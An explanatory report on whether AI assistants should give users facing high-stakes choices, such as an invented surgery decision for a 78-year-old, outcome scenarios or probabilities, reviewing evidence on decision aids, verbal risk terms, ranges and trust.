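# Should AI assistants present outcome scenarios or probabilities to users facing high-stakes choices?

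## What exactly is the choice between scenarios and probabilities?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. People use these assistants for recipes and homework, but also for decisions that are hard to reverse, like whether to have an operation, settle a lawsuit, put savings into a business or leave a job. About a third of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026).

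When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, an assistant can describe scenarios, which are ways events could unfold after the user takes an option, such as a best, likely or worst case. It can also give probabilities, which show how likely a given result is for people like the user who take that option. Doctors faced this choice long before AI assistants existed. Some use decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or programs that set out the options, outcomes and values for one specific decision. Some surgeons instead talk a patient through the best and worst cases.

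### A decision that the figures leave open

The following case is invented, and so are its figures. A surgeon offers a woman of 78 a major operation. One year later, people like her are in these situations:

| After one year | Of 100 who have the operation | Of 100 who decline |
|---|---|---|
| Have died | 15 | 5 |
| Need daily help | 15 | 60 |
| Live independently | 70 | 35 |

The operation triples her chance of dying within the year. It also doubles her chance of living independently at the end of it. What she should do depends on how bad she thinks it would be to need daily help, and a little arithmetic makes this exact. Let living independently count as 1, death as 0, and needing daily help as some value *h* that only she can supply. Weighting each result by how often it occurs gives the expected value of each option:

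- operation: 0.70 + 0.15*h*
- no operation: 0.35 + 0.60*h*

The two options score the same when *h* is about 0.78. A woman who would hate to have strangers wash and dress her might put *h* at 0.4, and then the operation scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.59. A woman who mainly wants to be alive when her grandchild is born might put it at 1, and then declining scores higher, by 0.95 to 0.85. Neither woman is mistaken. The calculation is crude because it ignores pain and everything after the first year, but a more detailed one would depend just as much on the patient's values.

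A choice of this kind is preference-sensitive, meaning that the best answer depends on what the person values as well as on the facts. The term comes from research on why rates of surgery differ so much between regions. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care* (2007) applies it to treatments with significant trade-offs in the quality or length of life, and contrasts them with repairing a broken hip, where the patient is in great pain, the diagnosis is clear and surgeons agree on the treatment. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* (2009) defines the term more narrowly, requiring that evidence for the superiority of one treatment be missing. Read strictly, this definition would exclude some obvious cases. For early breast cancer, good trials show that removing the breast and removing only the lump lead to about the same survival, but the woman still has to weigh the loss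 of a breast against the risk that the cancer returns locally, however good the evidence is.

*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) describes what happens when a doctor skips this step. In its example, Susan, also 78, has breast cancer and heart failure and accepts a mastectomy on her doctor's advice. The diagnosis is correct and the operation is routine. But she bitterly regrets the surgery after talking to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer troubled her. The paper calls this a preference misdiagnosis, which nobody investigates because no laboratory result would reveal it.

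### The same facts in four formats

Suppose the woman with the invented operation asks an assistant what to expect. It could tell her a story:

> "You would wake up in intensive care and spend some hard weeks learning to walk again. By next spring you could be cooking in your own kitchen and going to the shops alone. If you decline, you would go home this week, but over the following months you would come to need help washing and dressing."

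Everything here fits the figures, since it follows the commonest result of each option. The deaths are missing. Another storyteller could begin with one of the 15 people who die after the operation and stay just as close to the facts. (A story about one person's actual experience of an option is a patient narrative. This one is a scenario.)

The assistant could give single numbers:

> "Of 100 people like you who have the operation, a year later 15 have died, 15 need daily help and 70 live independently. Of 100 who decline it, 5 have died, 60 need daily help and 35 live independently."

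Now she knows how often each result occurs, and nothing about what it is like to live through it. The assistant might also admit that the numbers are not exact:

> "Of 100 people like you who have the operation, 10 to 20 have died a year later and 60 to 80 live independently. Of 100 who decline it, 2 to 8 have died and 25 to 45 live independently. In both groups, the rest need daily help."

These ranges, again invented, are lower and upper values for uncertain probabilities. A range can also describe a quantity, as in "patients stay in hospital for between 10 and 40 days", and people easily confuse the two. More records would narrow a range for a probability, but the length of stay would still vary from patient to patient.

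Finally, the assistant could describe scenarios and attach a probability to each:

> "Of 100 people like you who have the operation, 70 spend some hard weeks in hospital and then go back to living on their own, 15 stop recovering partway and need help every day, and 15 die within the year. If you decline, you go home now. Of 100 people who do that, 60 come to need daily help within the year, 35 still manage alone and 5 die."

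So an assistant can give a description, a count, or both, and the count can be more or less precise. A verbal probability, which is a word such as "likely" or "rare" in place of a number, is at the vague end and leaves the user to guess what number the speaker had in mind.

### Three meanings of "uncertain"

If the assistant adds that all this is uncertain, the woman may not know what it is uncertain about.

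Uncertainty may be about the outcome itself. Even if a risk of 15 in 100 is exactly right, nobody can say whether a particular person will be among the 15. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what we can't know, because it lies in the future, from what we don't yet know but could in principle find out.

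It may also mean that the 15 is in doubt. Van der Bles and her co-authors illustrate this with a coin that someone has tossed and covered. The probability of heads is one half. A person who knows that the coin lay heads-up before the toss should say about 51%. A person who suspects a trickster of supplying a two-headed coin has a bigger problem, because the whole calculation may be wrong. Medical figures raise similar doubts, and Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, sort them by source. In the case of the operation, they would include the following:

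- A different sample of patients would have produced a somewhat different count.
- Another analyst would have built the statistical model differently.
- Another hospital might define "living independently" in another way, or treat healthier patients.

Larger samples reduce the doubt that comes from sampling, but they do not remove differences in definitions or between hospitals.

Some doubts cannot be expressed as a range. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* (2022) compares two treatments that each seem to benefit about half of patients. For one, sound trials agree on a figure between 45% and 55%. For the other, it is unclear whether the researchers chose their outcome measures before or after seeing the results. An assistant that reported "about 50%" for both would hide this difference. Van der Bles and her co-authors call doubt about the quality of the evidence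 *indirect* uncertainty, and note that communicators usually convey it through caveats or a quality rating.

The third meaning is the assistant's confidence, or how likely its own statement is to be correct. The assistant may have misremembered the figure or taken it from a different operation. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (2024), a review of work on language models (the systems behind AI assistants), defines confidence this way and warns that a high score does not guarantee a right answer. Confidence and outcome probability can differ widely, as when an assistant is 95% confident that the death rate is 15 in 100. But if it tells the woman "I am 90% sure you would do well", she cannot tell whether 90 of 100 patients do well or whether the assistant thinks its optimistic answer is probably right.

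Common tests of language models do not separate these either. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz et al., 2024) argues that a test with an answer key checks whether the model's most likely answer matches the key. That works for a question about the capital of Peru. But if the question is whether a particular patient will be alive in a year, the best available answer is a probability, such as 15%, and one patient's fate cannot show whether that probability was right.

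### Why use a hundred other people?

The woman will either be alive in a year or not, and nobody can repeat her year 100 times and count how often she survives. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) concludes that we cannot measure a probability for one individual. But we can measure the average outcome in a large enough group, and reject a forecasting method whose predictions for that group disagree with it. That is why doctors, insurers and assistants use the frequency among people "like" the person who is asking.

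The difficulty is deciding which patients count as "like" the woman. In our invented example, the operation figures come from 100 patients. Fifty of them could climb a flight of stairs beforehand, and 4 of those (8%) died. Twenty-five had diabetes, and 5 of those (20%) died. The woman can climb stairs and has diabetes, so her risk could be given as 8%, 20% or the overall 15%. The natural solution is to count only patients who match her on both points, but there are just ten of them and one died, so a single further death would have doubled the rate.

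A person's estimated risk depends on which group they are compared with, which philosophers call the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates it by asking how likely a man named Sam is to die within 12 months. A statistician can match Sam to others by age, sex, smoking and exercise, but the answer changes with the list of characteristics, and any short list leaves out things that people know about Sam. A longer list does not obviously help, because the group shrinks until only Sam is left, and Dawid finds little evidence that the estimate would settle on some "deep" true risk along the way. Barreñada and his co-authors write that "[t]ruly individual risks do not exist". *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) adds that valid prediction methods can give very different risk estimates for the same patient.

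*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) disputes that this is a real problem, arguing that one can simply choose a method that is calibrated on the groups one cares about. A method is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An assistant that told all 100 patients "15 in 100" would be calibrated for the group as a whole, but its figure would be far too high for those who could climb stairs (8 in 100) and too low for those who could not (22 in 100). A method that gave each half its own figure would be better. This is sensible advice for whoever builds the method, but somebody still has to decide which groups matter, since the woman belongs to all of them at once.

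Dawid considers individual risk a deeply problematic concept, but still says that frequencies among people "like Sam" can be extremely helpful. An assistant that quotes such frequencies should say which people they describe and over what period, as Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013) advise in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*. In their example, a doctor tells a patient that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a "30-50% chance" of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients will have one, but some patients may expect trouble in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

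Outside medicine, there is often no obvious comparison group. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Karl's chance of failing could be estimated from how often he fails exams or from how often students fail statistics, and the two rates will usually differ. Similarly, someone with a lawsuit could look at their lawyer's record or at the record of similar claims. Some decisions have almost no comparison group. When Barack Obama called the intelligence on Osama bin Laden's whereabouts "a 55/45 situation", there was no set of similar raids to count, so the number expressed somebody's degree of belief. A user who asks about an unusual career move will often get the same kind of number, and should know that it is a degree of belief.

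### How to judge a format

Three tests help to compare the formats.

*What does the user understand?* Even if the woman likes the answer, she should also be able to say roughly how many people in 100 die with and without the operation, and within what time. She should also have some idea of what needing daily help would involve.

*How easily could someone use the format to steer her?* A hospital that earns money from operations could have its assistant say that surgery doubles her chance of living independently, while an opponent of surgery could have an assistant say that it triples her chance of dying. Both statements are true, but they give relative risks, which are ratios of one chance to another. In absolute terms, surgery means that 35 more people in 100 live independently and 10 more die. A speaker can also steer her through framing, which means stating the same fact as a gain or a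 loss, such as "85 survive" or "15 die." A format does worse on this test if it gives the speaker more choice over how to present the facts.

*Does the choice stay her own?* AI companies have begun to include a similar test in their rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) reorganised the company's public description of how its models should behave around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant can still give advice under this value. Mulley and his co-authors insist that a patient who asks for a recommendation should get one, once the doctor has confirmed what matters most to her. But an assistant that recommended the operation without asking the woman how she felt about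 daily help would fail this test, even if all its figures were right and she remembered them.

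## Do people choose better when they are given probabilities?

Researchers judge a decision by asking whether the person understood the options, and whether the option they chose fits what they said mattered to them. They do not judge it by whether the patient recovered, because a good choice can turn out badly. If the woman in the invented example has the operation and dies, she may still have chosen well. The largest body of evidence on both questions comes from trials of decision aids.

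### What decision aids achieve

Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical studies, has reviewed these trials since 2003. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), the latest update, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials involved 71 decisions, including heart treatments, cancer screening and joint replacement. They compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information, a risk assessment, a summary of a clinical guideline, information on another topic or nothing.

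The table gives the pooled results. The 95% interval is roughly the span of average effects that the trials leave plausible.

| Outcome | With a decision aid | 95% interval | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (out of 100) | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | High |
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | Moderate |
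| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 7.7 to 12.3 lower | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | High |
| Regret | 1.2 points lower | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 | High |

These are large effects. If 30 of every 100 people under usual care had an accurate idea of their risks, about 58 would with a decision aid. The two rows about feeling uninformed and unclear come from a questionnaire that measures decisional conflict, or how uncertain people feel about a choice.

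The third row comes closest to "choosing better", but it is the least certain of the benefits because only 21 of the 209 trials supplied results for it. The reports of 161 trials were also too vague to show whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid, and 34 trials had at least one feature with a high risk of bias. However, the 104 trials added in this update found effects in the same direction as the older ones.

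Decision aids made no difference to regret, since the interval in the last row includes zero. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a plain-language summary of the review, goes further and reports no unwanted effects. But its example of an unwanted effect is regret, and it gives no separate figure for distress. Reading "15 of 100 people die" could well upset a patient who never regrets her decision.

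### How much of this is due to the numbers?

It is tempting to conclude that people choose better when they get probabilities. The trials don't show this, for two reasons.

The first is what the aids competed against. A patient who reads about her own operation will know more about it than a patient who reads about something else or reads nothing, whatever form the information takes. Nobody in the usual-care groups received a carefully written set of scenarios as the rival format. (Some did receive a risk assessment, so they may have seen numbers as well, which would make the aids look less effective than they are.)

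The second is that a decision aid combines its figures with other help, such as questions about what matters most to the patient. If the woman of 78 uses an aid and then chooses in line with her values, the figures may have helped her, or the question about how bad it would be to need daily help, or both.

The risk perception result is more informative about numbers than the other results are. But it was almost bound to favour them, because someone who has just read "15 in 100" can repeat it, while someone who has never seen the figure has to guess.

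### How one review graded the formats

To isolate the effect of a format, researchers have to give two groups the same facts and change only the presentation. The Making Numbers Meaningful project searched for all such experiments on health information for the public, up to 2020. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) counts 1,119 findings on probabilities from 316 papers and compares them with 35 recommendations from the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, an expert collaboration that advises people who write decision aids.

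A single experiment can produce several findings. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) describes a hypothetical experiment that compares percentages, bar charts and icon arrays (pictures of, say, 100 figures with the affected ones coloured). It measures whether people remember the numbers, whether they can pick out the treatment most likely to help, and which treatment they choose. Comparing each of the three pairs of formats on all three outcomes gives nine findings.

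Two experts then scored each finding from 1 to 10 for credibility. They considered the sample size, the statistics, the quality of the measurements and whether the two versions were really comparable, and they set aside findings that scored 4 or less. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, explain how the remaining findings add up to a grade:

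- **Strong:** two or more findings agree, and at least one of them is highly credible.
- **Moderate:** two or more moderately credible findings agree, or a set that includes better ones agrees only in part.
- **Weak:** moderately credible findings agree only in part, or there is just one highly credible finding.
- **Insufficient:** there are too few findings, or they contradict each other.

"Strong" evidence here means that credible experiments agree, even if the effect is small or few people have studied it. For example, the evidence that readers remember an icon array better when it uses human figures instead of blocks is strong, though it consists of only two findings.

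### What is strong and what is missing

Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker's team found strong support for icon arrays that show the whole group, including the people who are not affected. Showing only the affected people makes the risk look bigger. However, Ancker and colleagues reported five conflicting findings on whether adding a full icon array to a number helps people find or remember a single probability, and only weak evidence that it helps them pick the larger of two. The case for icon arrays therefore has more to do with how large a risk seems than with what people can recall afterwards.

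Matching denominators also helped people calculate more accurately. The woman can easily compare 15 deaths in 100 with 5 deaths in 100. If her surgeon had said "3 in 20" for the operation and "50 in 1,000" for declining it, the risks would have been the same, but she would have had to do arithmetic to compare them.

The third strong result is that writing a risk as "1 in X" tends to make it seem larger or more worrying than another numerical form would, which is a reason to avoid the format. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in 16 of 22 findings. For example, "1 in 20" tends to feel like more than "5 in 100". There is also weak evidence that the format may make risks harder to compare, since "1 in 7" is a greater risk than "1 in 20" although 7 is the smaller number.

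Whether to write "5%" or "5 in 100" seems to matter less. There is strong evidence that people judge the two to be equally large. The six findings on number formats conflict when the task is to find or remember a single figure. At least for these tasks, *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, is too confident in calling statements such as "X out of 100 people like you" consistently easier to understand than percentages. Such statements usefully name a group, but a percentage can do this too, as in "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes", which Trevena and colleagues find acceptable.

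Elsewhere the evidence is thin:

- Only one credible finding compares words with numbers on memory, and it showed no difference after four months.
- No usable finding compares words with numbers on trust.
- The support for adding labels such as "high" or "normal" to a figure is weaker than the advice to do so would suggest.
- Research on ranges and on interactive displays is too sparse or inconsistent to settle much.
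- Most experiments measured what people thought or intended straight after reading, and few followed what they did.

Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) add that common problems in how researchers report these experiments make them hard to evaluate or repeat.

For an assistant choosing between scenarios and probabilities, the project's biggest gap is that it included only experiments in which every version carried the same quantitative information. This excluded scenarios without figures, so the review can help an assistant decide how to present a probability, but not whether a good description would serve the user better. Even among numerical formats, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker write that "there is no 'best' method of communicating probabilities," because a format that helps with one goal can do badly on another.

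### What people hear in "common" and "rare"

The evidence against using words in place of numbers is much clearer. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies, 24 of which asked members of the public to put a number on words such as "rare" and "likely". The average estimate for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and the average for "common" from 34% to 71%. Individual estimates varied far more, from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so some people gave "rare" a higher number than others gave "common".

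These words also have official meanings in medicine leaflets, where European Commission guidelines issued in 1998 tie each word to a range of frequencies. The table compares those ranges, as reproduced in *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), with the public's interpretations from Andreadis and her co-authors.

| Word | Meaning on a European leaflet | Average public reading | Range of individual readings |
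|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 5% to 100% |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 59% | 10% to 100% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 18% | 0% to 90% |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10% | 0% to 80% |

The average reader takes "rare" to mean a frequency at least 100 times the one intended in the leaflet. In two studies totalling 1,053 participants, about 70% gave a figure outside the official range. These errors are understandable, since few people would use "common" in everyday speech for something that happens to 3 people in 100.

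On the European scale, the woman's risk of dying within a year is "very common" with the operation (15 in 100) and "common" without it (5 in 100). The public reads those terms as 60% and 59%. If she read them the same way, she would greatly overestimate both risks and see almost no difference between them, although she needs to know that difference to decide.

Other words have the same problem. Büchter and colleagues mention a study in general practice where patients took "almost never" to mean about 10%. Severity makes a modest difference. In the pooled estimates of Andreadis and colleagues, people took "rare" to mean 10% for a severe event and 14% for a mild one.

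### Words against numbers in trials

Finding out whether numbers serve people better than words requires comparing the two, not just asking what the words mean. Büchter and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials in which participants read a short leaflet about a medicine. About half the leaflets gave the frequency of side effects in the European terms, such as "common" and "rare", and the rest used numbers. On average, participants who read "common" estimated the risk 35 percentage points higher than those who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the difference was 10 points.

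One of the trials involved 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* that patients who read "common" gave a mean estimate of 34.2%, compared with 8.1% for those who read the number. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%. Patients who read numbers gave much more accurate estimates, though 2.1% is still more than 20 times the upper limit for "rare".

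The format also changed what people said they would do. In the ten trials, people given numbers were more willing to take the medicine than people given words, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale when the side effect was "common". Ancker and colleagues found the same pattern, with words influencing intentions more than numbers did in eight of ten findings. Greater willingness to take a drug is not in itself a better choice, because some patients have good reasons to refuse. But a patient is misinformed if she refuses because she thinks a third of users will have a side effect when the true figure is a few in 100.

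Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials, nearly always with people who only imagined being ill, and tested only the European terms. For other words, Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people respond differently to a word than to a number, but could not predict which would seem larger. Nobody has shown that better wording makes patients safer. None of the 27 studies of medicine information that Yang and colleagues reviewed directly showed fewer medication errors or less harm from medicines.

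An assistant can give both a word and a number, as in "rare (fewer than 1 in 1,000)", which is better than the word alone. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports an experiment in which readers given only words made higher and less accurate estimates of risk than readers given words with numbers. Adapting the information to the individual reader made estimates less accurate when it contained only words, but not when it also included numbers. This matters for assistants because they adapt almost everything they write to the user.

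It is less clear whether a word and a number together work as well as the number alone. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people in which adding the European word to a numerical band raised estimates for every side effect, four of them significantly. Ancker and colleagues judged the evidence on combinations inconsistent. The order of the word and number may explain part of this. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". People gave most weight to whatever came first. They tended to choose outcomes at or beyond the far end of the possible range when the word came first, while their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one when the number did. An assistant that uses a word should therefore put the number before it.

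### What people prefer to receive

Many doctors avoid numbers because they think patients do not want them. Andreadis and colleagues cite a survey in which about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. In another, family doctors used numbers or charts for heart risk in 27% of visits.

In 10 of the 12 patient groups that Andreadis and her co-authors found, a majority preferred numbers, either alone or with words. The majorities ranged from 54% to 95%.

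A sizeable minority of people prefer words to numbers. Among 81 parents asked about the care of newborns, 53% preferred words. Among 210 cancer patients, 38% wanted words and numbers together, 28% wanted words only, 16% wanted numbers only, and the rest had no preference. Ancker and colleagues rate the general preference for numbers over words alone as moderately well supported, but find no stable preference between different kinds of number or between numbers and pictures. An assistant could ask users which they prefer, but a user's preference for words does not make the words any clearer.

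### People who find numbers hard

One objection is that all this assumes a reader who is good with numbers, and many people are not. Büchter and colleagues report that among participants in the trials who read the frequency of a side effect as a number, only 9% to 50% then gave the correct figure, depending on the trial and the side effect. People with lower numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, are also less comfortable with numerical risks and less inclined to ask for them.

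But low numeracy is an argument against words as well, because a person who cannot do much with "5 in 100" gains little from "common". In the same trials, people given words made larger errors than people given numbers, and Andreadis and colleagues expect that low numeracy also makes it harder to translate a word into a frequency.

Pictures look more promising. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that adding icon arrays to numbers substantially improves understanding, even among people with very low numeracy, and that the benefit lasts. *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* cites some evidence that the arrays help people with low numeracy most, but it also cites a clinical study in which patients who saw them remembered the exact figures less well.

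Two experiments from the Netherlands suggest that the format in which probabilities are shown can matter very little. The first, *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* (van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2024), asked 219 women without breast cancer to imagine that they had it. The women saw how many of 100 patients would be alive after ten years with no further treatment, with hormone treatment, or with hormone treatment and chemotherapy. One group saw the figures in plain text, another in a bar graph and a third in an icon array.

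Comprehension did not differ significantly between formats. On the three questions about the main point, such as which option kept the most women alive, 84% of participants got full marks with the text, 84% with the graph and 82% with the icon array. On the four questions about exact numbers, 42%, 36% and 30% did. Scores did differ by health literacy, which the researchers measured by asking how much trouble the women had with medical forms and written information. Women with high health literacy had 2.66 times the odds of a better score on the main point (95% interval 1.28 to 5.55), and no format removed this difference.

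This shows that a well-organised paragraph with counts out of 100 can do about as well as a chart, which is encouraging for an assistant that replies in text. It does not show that numbers are useless, because all three groups had them. The experiment was designed to detect medium-sized differences and could have missed small ones.

In the second experiment, all 282 participants, who were new to the study, saw the survival figures, but one group saw a list of side effects without frequencies. The other groups were told which side effects affected 1 to 10 women in 100 and which affected more than 10, using text or bars, with or without a description of what the side effects were like. Giving the frequencies had no measurable benefit. Of the women who didn't see them, 52% correctly answered all the questions about the trade-off between survival and side effects, compared with 35% to 45% in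 the other groups, but the difference was not significant. On average, women in every group felt equally well informed.

This result counts against the view that more numbers always help, but the test was narrow. A woman could answer the trade-off questions without frequencies if she understood that more treatment brings more side effects. The frequencies did affect how risky hormone treatment seemed. Women who saw the bare list rated its risk at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.4 among those who saw the frequencies as bars without descriptions.

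The experiment also provides some evidence on whether side-effect frequencies cause distress, which the Cochrane summary leaves open. On a scale from 1 to 5, negative feelings averaged 2.4 among women who saw no frequencies and between 2.3 and 2.6 among those who did, so the frequencies did not noticeably increase distress on average. Women with low health literacy felt somewhat worse than the others (2.6 against 2.3) whichever version they read. All the women were imagining an illness, and patients who have just been diagnosed may react differently.

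## Does a range tell people more than a single number?

Suppose the assistant gives the woman of 78 two ranges in one answer. Of 100 people like her who have the operation, 15 die within a year, "perhaps 10 to 22". People who decline it usually go on managing alone for "between 5 and 24 months". (Both ranges are invented, like the rest of her case.)

More records would narrow the range for the death rate, which is a probability, but not the range of months, which is an outcome that varies from patient to patient. For example, 1,500 deaths among 10,000 patients would give a death rate of about 14 to 16 in 100.

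If the woman mixes up the two kinds of range, she might think that "10 to 22" means 10 for fit patients and 22 for frail ones, and that her risk must be 10 because she can climb stairs. She might also think "5 to 24 months" means doctors haven't studied the question properly, and wait for better research that would not help her. The assistant can prevent both mistakes by explaining the first range with "nobody knows the death rate exactly" and the second with "people differ this much".

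### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Many experts leave out ranges because they fear looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this fear with 4,249 participants. In the first, one group read an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. A second group also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

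The table shows the pooled results of the four experiments in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Compared with the number alone | Number with a range | Number with a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (no clear effect) | −0.21 |

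The vague caveat did much more damage than the range. In the unemployment example, the damage was also unwarranted, because the real margin was only about 5% either way. Readers who weren't told the size of the error seem to have imagined a larger one.

The exact wording mattered too. In an experiment on a fall in unemployment, a range beside the central figure did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but a range without a central figure did, and so did "±99,000". In a later experiment on migration, the "±" did not clearly reduce trust. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, because readers did not notice any uncertainty. The team also tested a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers. Those who saw the unemployment rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found it slightly less certain but trusted it just as much.

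These experiments were about present facts, but the woman wants to know the probability of a future outcome. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) is closer to her case. The researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat reduced trust in the source. A second experiment, with 2,309 British adults, used the daily number of deaths, either for the past week or for the week ahead. The range did not significantly reduce trust in either case, but the caveat made people trust the number less.

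Other research mostly finds that communicating uncertainty does little to reduce trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies found none individually. One exception, cited by Kerr and colleagues, is a study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists. In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 people read a fictitious health authority's statement that a vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. When the finding was overturned, the authority lost less trust if it had communicated uncertainty at the start.

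People can also react to a range in opposite ways, which an average effect of zero would hide. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues describe research on environmental risks in which 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. In focus groups on breast screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and made them trust the information less, while women with more education tended to accept it.

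### Do readers use the width?

Some evidence suggests that a range can leave readers' trust in a number intact because they don't take the range in, which would not be much of an achievement. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the unemployment range did not significantly change how certain readers found the number. In the British COVID-19 experiment, people who read that 591 deaths a day were expected, "range between 371 and 1081", found the figure no more uncertain than people who read only "about 591".

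One explanation is that readers had nothing to compare the range's width with. Few people know whether 142,000 is a lot of uncertainty for an unemployment figure. A patient may have the same trouble with "10 to 22 in 100", so an assistant should explain what the width means for the decision.

Whether a range tells the woman more than a single number depends on whether her choice would change somewhere inside it. We can check this with the earlier calculation if we assume that 15 in 100 people need daily help after the operation, whatever the death rate. If she values life with daily help at 0.4 (where death is 0 and living independently is 1), declining scores 0.59. The operation scores 0.81 if 10 in 100 die and 0.69 if 22 in 100 die. It scores higher than declining across the whole range, so she can ignore the uncertainty about the death rate.

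If she puts the value at 0.75, declining scores 0.80. The operation scores 0.86 at the low end of the range and 0.74 at the high end, so declining becomes the better choice when the death rate passes about 16 in 100. The range shows how close the decision is, which the single figure of 15 would not have shown, and gives her a good reason to ask how many of this surgeon's own patients died.

### Dislike of uncertain probabilities

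Ranges can also make people avoid an option because of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose probabilities are uncertain. Suppose one hospital's death rate is known to be 15 in 100. Another hospital uses a newer technique, and its rate is equally likely to be 10 or 20 in 100. The woman's chance of dying at the second hospital is the average of those two rates, which is also 15 in 100. If she will have only one operation and cannot find out more beforehand, the uncertainty about the rate does not change her chance of surviving. Many people would still prefer the first hospital.

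The physician Paul Han and his colleagues studied this reaction using estimates of cancer risk. In their focus groups with 48 adults, described in a review by van der Bles and colleagues, many said that a range worried them more than a single figure, though others felt no difference or the opposite. In later experiments by Han's team, people read that their own risk was either 9% or between 5% and 13%. The range caused more worry, though *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the effect depended on how optimistic people were. The effect was also stronger when the range appeared as text rather than as a graphic, which matters for an assistant because most of its answers are text.

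Because of such findings, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) advises caution about probability ranges, on the grounds that they can upset people, confuse them and bias their choices against the less certain option. But the experiments behind this advice used hypothetical scenarios, and more worry is not always a worse response. An assistant can at least avoid one source of bias by giving ranges for both options or for neither. If it gave a range only for the operation, declining would look like the better-understood choice even if the evidence for it were just as limited.

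The two major reviews of how to present health numbers, by Bonner and colleagues and by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, both call for more research on communicating uncertainty.

### What weather forecasts show

The evidence is more encouraging in weather forecasting, where researchers have studied the decisions people make with forecasts. Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington gave participants a virtual budget and asked them to decide whether to salt the roads. They paid for any salt they used, and paid a penalty if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, which builds on this experiment, reports that people who saw the chance of freezing made more accurate decisions and trusted the forecast more than people who saw only the expected overnight low.

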